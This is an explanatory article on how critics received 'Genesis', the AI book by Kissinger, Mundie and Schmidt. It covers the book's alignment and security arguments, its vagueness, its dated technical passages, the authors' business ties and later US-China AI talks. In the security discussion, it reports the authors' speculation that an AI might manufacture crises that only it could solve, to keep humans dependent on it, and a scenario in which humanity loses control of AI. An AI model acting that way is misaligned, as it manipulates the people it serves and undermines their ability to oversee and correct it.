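# How reviewers received "Genesis", the AI book by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt

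## What is "Genesis", and who reviewed it?

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a book by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to politics, war, wealth, science and human nature. Little, Brown and Company published it in New York on 19 November 2024. Kissinger had died a year earlier at the age of 100, and his co-authors completed the manuscript. The three write mostly about the coming of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. They treat AI as a turning point for humanity, comparable to the printing press or nuclear weapons. Much of the argument among reviewers is about this framing.

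### Authors and publication

Kissinger, born in Germany in 1923, taught at Harvard University for two decades before serving Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, according to the publisher's biographies in Hachette Book Group's *Henry A Kissinger*. Schmidt joined Google in 2001 as chief executive and later became its executive chairman. Mundie worked at Microsoft from 1992 to 2014, retired as its chief research and strategy officer, and still advises the company on quantum computing and cybersecurity.

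Kissinger and Schmidt had previously written a book about AI, *The Age of AI* (2021), with Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. In a review of *Genesis* for DigFin, a finance and technology site, the reviewer found the earlier book cautious and attributed the new one's many "what-ifs" to how fast the field had moved in the three years between them.

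John Murray published the British edition, and Hachette UK lists a £12.99 edition for July 2025. The publisher's sales description, which the library lending service OverDrive reproduces, calls the book a New York Times, USA Today and Los Angeles Times bestseller but gives no date or rank.

The title page of Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024) credits the book as written "with" Eleanor Runde and names the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, as author of the foreword. Ferguson's argument, which also appears in the Czech edition, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2025), draws on the history of nuclear fission. German chemists discovered fission in 1938. Scientists built a bomb with it in little more than five years, but the first nuclear power plant did not start up until 1951, and the world now has about 12,500 warheads and 436 working reactors. Ferguson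 concludes that it would be a grave error to assume people will use AI mainly for productive purposes. Ajit Balakrishnan (2024), in *Genesis*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, quotes Ferguson's warning but attributes it to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt.

The book has eight chapters in three parts. Part one, "In the Beginning", covers discovery, the brain and reality. In it, the authors say that the average AI supercomputer processes information at 120 million times the speed of the human brain. The reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) repeats this figure without examining it.

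Part two, "The Four Branches", covers politics, security, prosperity and science. In politics, the authors consider what happens when rulers have a machine that always makes the correct choice. Under prosperity and science, they imagine cheap synthetic substitutes for oil and gas, and longer lives through genome editing. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024) singles out both examples. The authors worry that many people will become passive consumers of AI-generated content, but they don't expect the loss of paid work to ruin anyone's character. They cite the rich and the retired as an existing model for life without it.

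Part three, "The Tree of Life", is a single chapter on strategy, followed by a short conclusion. The authors end by recommending "sober optimism", an attitude between blind faith in AI and unjustified fear of it.

### The main claims

Mundie discussed four of the book's questions at the London School of Economics on 30 January 2025, in a talk listed as LSE's *Genesis* (2025). They were how AI will alter people's perception of reality, what part humans will keep in discovering new knowledge, what kinds of control autonomous AI will need, and whether it could set off a new phase of human evolution. Most of the claims that reviewers later disputed are answers to these questions.

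A modern AI system learns from data instead of following rules written out by engineers, and people often cannot reconstruct why it gave one answer and not another (the "explainability" problem). Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt argue that if machines keep producing correct findings that no human can retrace, people may stop testing the findings and start deferring to the machine. The scientific method would then give way to something like the obedience that rulers once claimed by divine right, which they call "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The New York Journal of Books review quotes their shorter phrase for this danger, "information without explanation". Ferguson traces the worry to "How the Enlightenment Ends", an essay Kissinger published in The Atlantic in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

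Near its start, *Genesis* asks whether humans should choose their own objectives and use AI to reach them, or let AI help choose some of the objectives. It then draws its best-known distinction, between two "alignment" problems, in a passage that DigFin's reviewer quotes. Technical alignment means making an AI system act according to human values and intentions, and AI researchers used "alignment" this way well before *Genesis*. Diplomatic alignment is the book's own term for getting humans to agree with one another about AI.

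The two problems are linked, because engineers cannot build shared values into a machine until someone has decided what those values are. The authors do not think good and evil are self-evident. They write, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024), that "no single culture should expect to dictate to another" the morality of the machines it relies on, so machines would have to learn different rules for each country and ideally for each user. But Balakrishnan reports that they also think a dangerous AI built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so no country can solve the problem by controlling only its own machines. Countries would therefore need to share some minimum set of values, and diplomats would have to negotiate it.

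The former diplomat Mitchell Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, describes two proposals for how states might do this. One is a supranational body that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate operations. The other is a protocol between the United States and China for managing the dangers jointly. Without proper alignment, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt would prefer that nobody allow an AI surpassing human intellect to emerge. They also reject relying on training alone, because they think that teaching an AI to understand people and then hoping it respects them is neither safe nor likely to work.

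In the chapter on strategy, the authors reduce the human side of the problem to one question: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" They call the first course coevolution, in which humans change themselves, biologically or through implants, to keep pace with AI. They discuss brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain's electrical signals directly to a device, and breeding a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI. They object that humanity could split into lines of very unequal power, and that people whose minds AI had enhanced would come to depend on it physically as well as mentally.

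Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt argue that extreme self-redesign by humans is "generally undesirable" and might backfire. They think humans should instead try to make the machines more like themselves, by encoding in them an understanding of human nature. That requires people to say what is worth preserving in human nature, and the authors propose to start by defining dignity. The lawyer Ralph Losey quotes this argument at length in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. The Washington Times opened its publication-day report by saying that humanity must prepare to lose its place in charge of the Earth, and that people might need to consider engineering themselves biologically. Both ideas are in the book, but the report's opening doesn't mention that the authors advise against the second.

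The claim about security is the strangest of the four, and it needs some setting up. The authors describe a security dilemma, a situation in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten its rivals into doing the same. With superintelligence as the prize, they think the dilemma threatens human survival. Ferguson lists six outcomes that they sketch, none of which he finds attractive:

- many rivals race one another, and humanity loses control of the technology;
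- a single winner dominates everyone else, free of the usual checks and balances;
- several superior intelligences exist side by side;
- the companies that own AI gather total economic, military and political power;
- AI takes hold most deeply in religious structures and not in states;
- open-source release puts weaker but still substantial AI in the hands of small groups.

The authors expect the third and find some hope in it. In their view, several superior AIs could act as counterweights and keep world affairs in balance better than human statesmen have, since the traditional methods "require perfection in human performance". They conclude, in a passage Losey quotes, that certain dangers AI creates, above all for diplomats and armed forces, can be "managed successfully only by AI itself". They compare AI to a mediator in a bitter divorce, whom both sides accept because neither trusts the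 other. They hedge the claim with "in our current view" and "our belief, and hope".

This is in tension with the warning about unexplained authority. A government that hands its security to an AI whose reasoning it cannot follow has accepted the kind of authority the authors fear, and they concede this when they call the case an instance of "the dilemma of dependence". In the conclusion they go further and ask whether an AI might manufacture crises that only it could solve, to remind humans that they need it. They present the whole book as a choice between control and utility, but don't say who should make it.

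### The reviewers

The reviews of *Genesis* are few and uneven. The earliest were three trade reviews, short notices for booksellers and librarians that often appear before the book does. Publishers Weekly ran the most hostile of them on 9 August 2024, more than three months before publication. Kirkus Reviews followed on 11 October with a friendlier, slightly puzzled review. Library Journal's reviewer thought the argument stayed hypothetical.

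In the press, Balakrishnan's warm review came out on 27 December 2024, and Reiss's more anxious one appeared in The Spectator's issue of 18 January 2025. Reiss, a former chief US negotiator with North Korea over its nuclear weapons, knew Kissinger personally. He was an administrator at the College of William and Mary while Kissinger was its chancellor, from 2000 to 2005, according to a Lake Placid News column, *World View* (2025). The column retells Reiss's review and adds no judgement of its own. The Washington Times piece is a news report based on an advance copy, not a review. The New York Journal of Books gave the book a mixed but respectful review. Daniel S. Smith, who writes as a historian, reviewed it on a Times of Israel blog before the US election of November 2024. In that review, titled *Genesis*, he thanks Ferguson and the publisher for arranging his advance copy.

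Two reviews appeared in foreign-policy journals. Sean Coleman (2025), a retired US Navy man and former university administrator, reviewed the book for American Diplomacy in February. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, he reads it chiefly as a warning about concentrated power, in companies as well as in autocratic states. James Lockhart (2025), of the University of Texas at El Paso, published a two-page review, *Genesis*, in the September issue of International Affairs.

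The remaining reviewers write about AI or business. Losey published his long, admiring essay in June 2025 with EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, and DigFin recommended the book to financiers and entrepreneurs. The sharpest of these reviewers is the blogger who wrote Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) and found the book frustrating but somewhat important. The same text also appeared as *Book review* on LessWrong, a forum whose members follow AI risk closely, and on Goodreads, so the three postings are one opinion. Trevor Quirk's essay "Perplexity" appeared in The Hedgehog Review on 7 July 2025, and Bunk's *Genesis* lists it as a review of the book.

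Few reviews from other large newspapers have turned up. A bookseller's page, The Nile's *Genesis*, quotes praise from the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and The Economist alongside tributes from technology executives. These quotes are better read as endorsements gathered to sell the book than as independent reviews. The Financial Times extract is the single word "Compelling". The Spectator extract on the same page accurately quotes Reiss calling the book "an impassioned warning and an urgent challenge", but it omits his doubts that either proposal for controlling AI could work. The other extracts may omit similar reservations.

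Reviews in other languages are even rarer. The Prague publisher Prostor published Martin Pokorný's Czech translation in 2025, but no Czech review was found. Its subtitle has "human creativity" in place of "the human spirit". The only foreign-language opinion found is a scathing reader post in Portuguese on Goodreads, where about 1,490 people have rated the book and the most common rating is three stars out of five. Critics outside the English-speaking world may well have written about it, though.

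## Did reviewers find its large claims convincing or too general?

Most of the disagreement was about the book's civilizational framing, its treatment of AI as a turning point for humanity. Admirers liked the scale of the claims. Critics complained that the authors offered little evidence, that their advice was too vague to follow, or that their account of existing AI was out of date. Most of them didn't dispute that AI is important. Even Bayesian Investor, a blogger who found the book frustrating, thinks the authors are largely right that AI is a big deal.

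### Praise for the framing

Coleman values the book for treating AI as a force comparable to nuclear power or the printing press, one that could shift the international order in unpredictable ways. He accepts the comparison without testing it, and it leads him to his main worry, concentrated power. He likes the book's question of whether the largest AI companies have become close to sovereign.

The DigFin reviewer came to *Genesis* from *The Age of AI*, which had seemed worthy but unexciting and had told people who followed the field little they didn't know. The earlier book "lacked imagination", and the new one had it. The reviewer in the New York Journal of Books was less sure that this was a gain. After collecting phrases such as "a new phase in human evolution" and "a question of human survival", the reviewer called the hyperbole "both a strength and a weakness". It suits a sketch of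 what AI might do for people or to them, but it sometimes tips over into something like theology, with AI as a philosophical co-ruler and even some thoughts about first contact with aliens. The reviewer also credits the authors with caution, since they describe today's AI systems as "deeply flawed". (The same reviewer twice gets the title wrong and calls the book *The Age of AI*.)

Balakrishnan wondered what another book on AI could offer him, but says his doubts vanished within ten minutes. He bases this more on the authors than on their argument, concluding that anything written by such an experienced trio must be wise and not the usual hype. Kirkus Reviews gives more guarded praise in its verdict, "Astute if often oddball insights".

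### Thin evidence

Publishers Weekly was the first to find the book's large claims unconvincing, and the bluntest. Its reviewer said that "Genesis" offers very little evidence, relies heavily on speculation and hurries past the known limitations of AI. The reviewer's example is sentience, the capacity to have experiences. The authors think machines could one day achieve it, but the reviewer saw no basis for this except a faith that technological progress is inevitable.

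A passage that Smith quotes does contain a short argument. *Genesis* describes AI systems that select, test and discard millions of options, and predicts that they will in time reach conclusions about history, humans and intelligent machines, "developing a rudimentary self-consciousness in the process". The idea seems to be that a machine that works out what intelligent machines are like also works out something about itself. But a system might describe itself accurately without feeling anything. The argument supports self-description at most, so the reviewer has a point about sentience.

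Elsewhere, Genesis is more careful than the charge suggests. In a passage quoted by the blogger Bayesian Investor, it says that AIs probably cannot possess dignity, because they are not born, do not die and "feel neither insecurity nor fear". It says people should treat them, philosophically, "like literary characters". The blogger thinks this passage shows a limited understanding of where AI is heading. But on page 205, quoted by Losey, the book allows that an AI might belong to "a separate, similarly dignified category" and deserve its own standard of treatment. It argues for defining dignity partly because nobody could otherwise tell whether an AI had qualified. These passages show uncertainty about the question more than faith in an answer.

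Library Journal's reviewer found no persuasive or scientific argument for part one's claim that AI is an unstoppable force most people will soon be unable to comprehend. Genesis does argue that AI is unstoppable, but on political and economic grounds. In Reiss's summary, research will not stop because too much money, ego and power are at stake, and because each state fears that second place could mean permanent servitude. Reiss calls this realistic. It reasonably explains why stopping would be hard, but it doesn't show that stopping is impossible. The authors themselves would prefer that nobody allow a superhuman AI to emerge without proper alignment, which makes sense only if people still have some choice.

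*Genesis* has about 220 pages of text and some 18 pages of notes. Notes can support statements about the past or present, but most of the disputed statements are forecasts. Some of the present-day numbers also need more explanation than a source can give. For example, the book claims that an AI supercomputer processes information 120 million times as fast as the brain, which means little unless readers know which operations are counted. Smith quotes this figure and then quotes Bill Gates, who says that a signal in the brain travels at 1/100,000th the speed of a signal in a silicon chip. Smith treats the two ratios as support for the same point, although they differ by a factor of 1,200. They could both be right, since the rate of processing and the speed of a signal are different quantities.

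### Vagueness

Publishers Weekly also objected that *Genesis* gives no usable advice. The book recommends developing AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions", which the reviewer called "a vague cop-out".

Genesis does go further than that phrase. Balakrishnan reports that the authors want scientists to find safeguards that engineers can build into every AI system. They want regulators to ensure that training data is democratic and inclusive, and that training methods are open to public scrutiny. The separate rules that machines would learn for each country and user would stay "within baseline constraints", according to a passage quoted by The Washington Times. The authors also make proposals for international control.

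Each of these items still requires hard choices. A regulator can't enforce "democratic" training data without deciding what counts as democratic. The authors also hold that no culture should dictate morality to another, so it's unclear why an undemocratic government should accept the requirement. Someone would also have to write the baseline constraints, and those would settle most of the disputes that the country-by-country rules leave open. The authors acknowledge the difficulty, calling agreement on human values "the philosophical, diplomatic and legal task of the century". "Vague" seems a fair criticism, but "cop-out" is too harsh because they have named the task and some of its parts.

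Bayesian Investor also finds the book's account of the dangers vague. Genesis asks whether networked AIs would be more opaque than single ones, whether people could still judge them as good or evil, and whether the result would be a "cycle of passivity", a passage the blogger quotes as an example of "frustratingly abstract" writing. The blogger is also suspicious of a reference to the days leading up to the first superintelligence, as if AI would cross that threshold on a particular date. The most serious criticism is that the blogger cannot tell whether the authors would regard the extinction of humanity or the loss of democracy as worse.

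That ranking would affect policy. Suppose a world authority could greatly reduce the risk of extinction from AI but would answer to no voters. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the loss of democracy might accept such an authority, while someone who fears the two about equally would probably refuse it. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt plainly care about survival. They call the race to superintelligence a dilemma "of existential nature", and The Washington Times reports that they are rooting for the human species. But a government couldn't work out from that concern alone how much self-rule to give up for survival.

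DigFin's reviewer makes the best case for leaving so much open. The reviewer concedes that a business book should usually contain less science fiction and more practical material, but argues that "We're all rushing around a corner" and that executives, regulators and investors will do better if they think about the what-ifs before those become practical questions.

This defence works for some of the book's questions. A company board or a ministry could answer "Who will make the choice to delegate, or not delegate, responsibility and authority?" now, by naming who may hand a decision to an AI and who may take it back. "Genesis" also asks how, exactly, AI would end poverty, which is a good question for anyone who promises that it will. The question about a cycle of passivity is much less useful to a decision-maker, because no particular choice depends on the answer.

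Bayesian Investor does find one clear, new idea in the pages on war: humans may become less of a target because they will no longer matter to military outcomes. That claim is specific enough to disagree with, unlike a string of questions.

### Dated technical description

The blogger Bayesian Investor, writing on 31 December 2024, thought the book's descriptions of current AI were its weakest parts. "Genesis" predicts, for example, phases in which machine intelligence "may feel eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". The blogger thought this was plausibly true of the best systems for a short time around 2021 or 2022, but that by the end of 2024 they seemed more like human children. "Genesis" also says that researchers have lately devoted serious attention to "groundedness", a reliable relationship between a machine's representations and reality. The blogger said this was true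 in 2022, but that people in the field had since increasingly treated the problem as solved.

The first example is stronger because the authors forecast something that had arguably already happened. The second is weaker because people can treat a problem as solved before they have solved it, and the blogger cites nothing to show that they had solved this one. The New York Journal of Books reviewer also warns that some scenarios may already feel dated, but doesn't say which.

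Bayesian Investor suspects a long delay between writing and publication. Losey, relying on an interview with Schmidt, says that Kissinger finished the last chapter in the week before he died, which accounts for a year of the delay. That doesn't explain why the description of AI fits 2022, and Mundie and Schmidt, who completed the manuscript, could have revised it. Losey didn't complain that the description was dated. He found the parts about AI "fairly easy and beautifully explained", which they could be even if they were two years old, and struggled instead with the strategy and philosophy.

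The book's datedness matters more for some claims than for others. Its warnings about superintelligence don't depend on whether AI in 2024 resembled an animal or a child, and they become more urgent if progress was faster than the authors realised. Its discussion of coevolution is more vulnerable to the criticism. Bayesian Investor reads the authors as cautiously optimistic about brain-computer interfaces and thinks they must be overrating the implants or underrating the speed of AI.

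The same difficulty applies even more to the idea of a hereditary line of people bred to work with AI. Reiss reports that *Genesis* gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right. The first members of such a line would still be children when the decade ended, so the idea is hardly feasible on the book's own timetable. *Genesis* advises against extreme self-redesign anyway.

### The same complaints about *The Age of AI*

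Reviewers had said similar things about the earlier book. Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, a review for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, found its description of AI nebulous and its research thin, and thought it would have been more relevant fifteen years earlier. In response to its call for governments, universities and companies to set limits on AI, he wrote that the question was "How?" He also suggested that reading the book as a policy briefing would remove most of its frustrations, which is close to DigFin's defence of *Genesis*. Sutherlin himself wrote that AI consciousness "may be only another terabyte away", a bolder guess than the one for which Publishers Weekly faulted *Genesis*.

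Russell Glenn (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the US Army War College, was much kinder. He called it a "short, effective primer" with authoritative arguments, and his only complaint was that readers well versed in AI would find little new. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) found the book fascinating, as did the reviewer for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. The earlier book therefore divided its readers too, with specialists in defence and foreign policy on both sides.

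Publishers Weekly disliked both *Genesis* and its predecessor, *The Age of A.I.*, for seemingly opposite reasons. Its 2021 review called the earlier book "stolid and unimaginative" and complained that it kept returning to a few familiar successes, such as the chess program AlphaZero and the antibiotic halicin. Three years later, the magazine faulted *Genesis* for too much speculation. The criticisms are compatible, since a writer can be dull about AI's past and still speculate carelessly about its future, and the magazine found little substance in either book. DigFin's reviewer also found the first book unimaginative but welcomed the speculation in *Genesis* as the remedy.

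The complaint that the authors assume AI is unstoppable also dates from the first book. Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, two academic critics of the technology industry, wrote in The American Prospect (2021) that the book keeps calling AI inevitable because people were starting to see that they had a choice. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called this attitude "technological determinism", the belief that technology develops along its own course and society can only adjust. The reviewer also thought the authors wanted people to accept being refused credit or a job by an AI without an explanation, and that they seemed to believe humans should adapt to AI rather than the reverse.

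*Genesis* differs on both of these last points. It treats the acceptance of unexplained decisions as one of the main dangers, and it argues for making machines more like humans. These positions may not have been a response to these critics. They do make *Genesis* less open to the objection than the first book, though it is not much better at answering Sutherlin's "How?"

### Machine discovery after 2024

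Whittaker and Suchman also wrote that *The Age of AI* describes "something bordering on the divine" that did not resemble the systems companies were then building, including large language models. This criticism was fair in 2021 but is much weaker now. *Genesis* opens with a chapter on discovery, and its authors expect AI to make discoveries by choosing the most promising lines of enquiry and testing them very quickly. The antibiotic halicin, an example in *The Age of AI*, was an early case of machine discovery, and in 2026 AI systems led the work on new mathematical proofs.

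Results like these support what the authors expected of machines. But Publishers Weekly complained about the evidence they gave readers in 2024, and later results don't show that they argued well for their forecast.

Mathematics also bears on Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's fear that people will defer to findings they cannot retrace. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. People can therefore have good reason to accept a result without following the proof themselves. This is a middle ground between the scientific method as the book describes it and the blind obedience the three men fear.

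Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a program can check a proof completely. The fear that Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt express is most serious in politics and security, where no program can check in the same way whether an AI's advice on a border dispute or a central bank's interest rate is correct. A proof is also not evidence that the system that found it feels anything, so the dispute over sentience is unchanged. The policy advice is no more specific than before, since a government that wants its AI to respect humanity's moral convictions still has to decide which convictions those are.

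## Was the book too optimistic, and did its authors' industry ties matter?

Reviewers disagreed about whether *Genesis* is optimistic. Balakrishnan thought its value lay in its hopeful ending, where the authors say they do not want "to instil a sense of apprehension" and call AI a new beginning for humankind. Reiss wrote that the authors "don't seem optimistic", and finished the book wondering whether people had felt like this in the months before August 1914. Publishers Weekly said the book "careens between the dystopian and utopian".

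### Which passages support each reading

Publishers Weekly gives examples of the book's fears and hopes. The fears include countries using AI to attack each other's digital infrastructure with powerful computer viruses, and people submitting to an authority that nobody can explain. The hopes include cheap substitutes for oil and gas, and longer lives. The authors can hold both without contradiction, because these hopes are mostly about what AI could invent and the fears are about what people and governments would do with it.

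Reiss takes his evidence from the book's passages on states. "Genesis" places humanity at a "hinge point of history" and says that keeping a balance among competing countries would take "a Herculean effort". Bayesian Investor notes that the book also compares humanity's readiness for AI with the Aztecs' readiness for the conquistadors.

Balakrishnan relies on the book's closing lines but drops "sober" from the phrase Smith quotes as "sober optimism". The authors are also recommending an attitude there, not predicting a result. Balakrishnan describes how the authors want people to face AI, while Reiss describes how well they expect governments to cope, so both can be right.

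Two other reviewers saw a mix of optimism and caution. The New York Journal of Books reviewer found "a sense of breathless inevitability" in the book's hopes, but credited the authors with taking war seriously, including the prospect that AI will shrink the gap between a human's intention and a lethal act. DigFin's reviewer thought the authors were trying to steer between utopia and dystopia.

Schmidt was more cheerful in person. The day after publication, he told Princeton students that AI would transform chemistry, science and mathematics, and that "you're the best generation to take it on", according to Princeton University. But he was encouraging students, so the talk is weak evidence of what he expects from governments.

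### Abundance and brain implants

Kirkus Reviews expected readers to "scratch their heads" over a promised golden age in which AI eliminates poverty, inequality and the need to work. According to the review, the book attributes this prediction to the people building AI. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt still take it seriously enough to write a long section on lives of pure leisure. Kirkus found their solutions ingenious but the subject hardly controversial.

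"Genesis" also expresses doubts. In a passage that DigFin quotes, the authors find it easy to imagine AI creating wealth, but ask how it would set "an absolute global baseline for our quality of life". Smith reports a partial answer: distribute divisible units of the wealth that AI models generate, so that people have a claim on AI's output without needing a job. It's unclear who would make the models' owners hand the wealth over, or whether people in countries with no AI companies would get any.

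Hachette Book Group's sales description expresses more confidence than the authors do. It says that AI "will help us to address enormous crises", including income inequality. Kirkus's doubt applies better to this description, and to AI's builders, than to authors who ask how this could be done.

Bayesian Investor reasonably objects to the authors' hopes for brain-computer interfaces. Implants could let people keep up with AI only if the implants improved about as fast as AI does. But surgeons have to test each new device in living patients, while a company can replace an AI model within months.

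Reviewers disagreed, however, about whether the authors were hopeful about implants. Balakrishnan presents brain chips as one of the book's examples of new risks. Smith says the authors call the fusion of humans with machines "merging with the divine". His own conclusion, that people must continue to merge with AI or become obsolete, goes further than the authors' advice.

### International control

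Reiss thought *Genesis* was most interesting on how hostile states might cooperate, but he doubted that either of its proposals would work. The first is a supranational body that would license AI production facilities. He asked whether a member government would still receive the benefits of AI if it planned to use them to suppress dissent, and how the body would enforce its rules. Each question makes the other harder to answer, because the body would lose control over repressive governments' AI if it excluded them, but might give them tools of repression if it let them in.

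The second proposal is a protocol between the United States and China. Reiss called the two governments' AI meetings in 2024 "all unproductive". In November of that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, but Reiss thought this agreement fell "miles short" of what was needed. He found it hard to imagine much more progress, because the countries were rivals and the United States was keeping its most advanced AI chips from China. Even if they reached a deal, he doubted that other states would accept a subordinate position forever.

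The two governments have since talked more than Reiss expected. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before that visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, supported putting AI on the agenda, arguing, much as *Genesis* does, that a model built in either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. It also said scepticism about official talks was appropriate.

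The first dialogue took place by September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). That month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said another dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

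Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Within one sentence he went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which could allow smaller attacks without a human. Either version covers more than the nuclear promise of 2024. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement.

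The obstacles Reiss named remain. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. Trump also told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A supranational licensing body therefore looks no closer than when Reiss wrote.

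Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, explained the difficulty in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. Companies face the same problem. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

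Reiss was too pessimistic about whether the governments would keep talking, but so far he has been right about control. The governments have announced channels and principles, but no licences, inspections or penalties. The promise to keep humans involved addresses the authors' fear in *Genesis* of obeying machines that nobody understands, but it is hard to reconcile with their belief that only AI can manage certain military and diplomatic dangers.

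### The authors' business interests

Smith raised the question of motive most directly, writing in a single sentence that the authors' optimism "may be colored by their interests". He may have meant intellectual interests, since he named no investment and his next sentence was about how Kissinger became interested in AI. But he later quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that technology entrepreneurs "naturally tend to sing the praises of their creations", which suggests he also meant commercial interests.

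Two of the authors had commercial interests. According to his biography on the Hachette Book Group page, Mundie advises Microsoft and invests in young companies working on AI, biotechnology, fusion energy and materials. Schmidt's biography there mentions his philanthropy and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit he founded in 2021 to strengthen American competitiveness in AI, but lists no investments.

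Schmidt had many ties to the AI industry. Venture funds that he ran or had a stake in had backed at least 57 AI companies, according to a Biden-era report that PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* summarises. He also held public posts relevant to the industry. He chaired the US Defense Department's Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine and Eric Schmidt's Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems*, and then the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise the government on AI.

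In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired that commission. The report, which Newsio reproduces, found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule. It added that the commission was made up of industry participants by design, including executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

Schmidt's role in defence grew after *Genesis* came out. On 3 July 2025 he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat, a drone manufacturer. President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) announced hundreds of thousands of drones for that year, including interceptors to destroy Russian drones and missiles. Swift Beat was to supply them at cost, so the deal is poor evidence of a profit motive, but it shows that he was running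 a weapons company within eight months of publishing a book with a chapter on AI and security.

Much of the published criticism of Schmidt's interests concerns his influence on government, not this book. In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, criticised him for pursuing business connections with China's AI industry while publicly warning about China. In *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, it argued that his own investments could benefit from a law he had helped shape, which subsidised American chipmaking. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the government was rolling out untested AI systems instead of building oversight, and that the AI commission had influenced legislation almost immediately.

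These critics may be right about Schmidt's influence without having shown anything about *Genesis*. His interests also conflict. An investor in Chinese AI might gain from better relations between the United States and China, while an arms maker might gain from worse ones, so nobody could have predicted from his investments alone that he would recommend a protocol with China.

### What the authors left out

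DigFin's reviewer complained more concretely that *Genesis*, with "former bigwigs from Google and Microsoft as co-authors", ignores whether the vast sums going into generative AI will ever pay off. The reviewer also found nothing in it about "AI slop" (masses of poor machine-made content), the "mass theft of IP", or the damage that the reviewer thinks AI has done to Google's search engine and Microsoft's LinkedIn. The contents page supports this to the extent that none of the eight chapters is about the AI business.

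The reviewer still recommended the book for its larger questions. That focus may innocently explain the gaps, since a book about the future of the species can reasonably skip the quality of search results. The first gap is harder to excuse. *Genesis* expects AI research to continue partly because so much money is at stake, so it needed to consider what would happen if investors lost that money. The reviewer uses the word "theft" for a practice whose legality is disputed between the companies and the owners of the works. But that dispute affects what data AI companies can use, and the authors have views on training data.

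Other parts of *Genesis* are unwelcome to the industry. Coleman thought its most compelling insight was about unchecked corporate power, and reported the authors' warning that governments could become "enfeebled" in their ability to influence AI. The New York Journal of Books reviewer noted their concern that private corporations, not democratic states, are largely steering the technology. The authors also want regulators to open training methods to public scrutiny, which could reveal whose work the companies had copied.

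That last demand is quite different from Schmidt's earlier position. In May 2023 he advised the government to leave AI regulation to the large technology companies, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). He may have changed his mind, or his co-authors may have prevailed. Either way, the book is tougher on the industry than Schmidt, a prominent investor in it, had been eighteen months earlier.

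### The endorsements

The publisher's page carries praise from twelve people and gives no employer for any of them. Half had ties to Microsoft, Google or OpenAI when the book came out:

| Endorser | Position or tie in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | chief executive of OpenAI |
| Satya Nadella | chief executive of Microsoft |
| Mustafa Suleyman | head of Microsoft's consumer AI division; co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought |
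| James Manyika | senior vice-president at Google |
| Bill Gates | co-founder of Microsoft |
| Larry Summers | member of OpenAI's board |

Schmidt used to run Google, Mundie still advised Microsoft, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Readers who don't recognise the names can't tell from the page that the authors' colleagues and business partners wrote much of the praise. The New York Journal of Books reviewer mentions the "glowing endorsements" from Gates and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, but not Gates's connection with Microsoft, Mundie's former employer.

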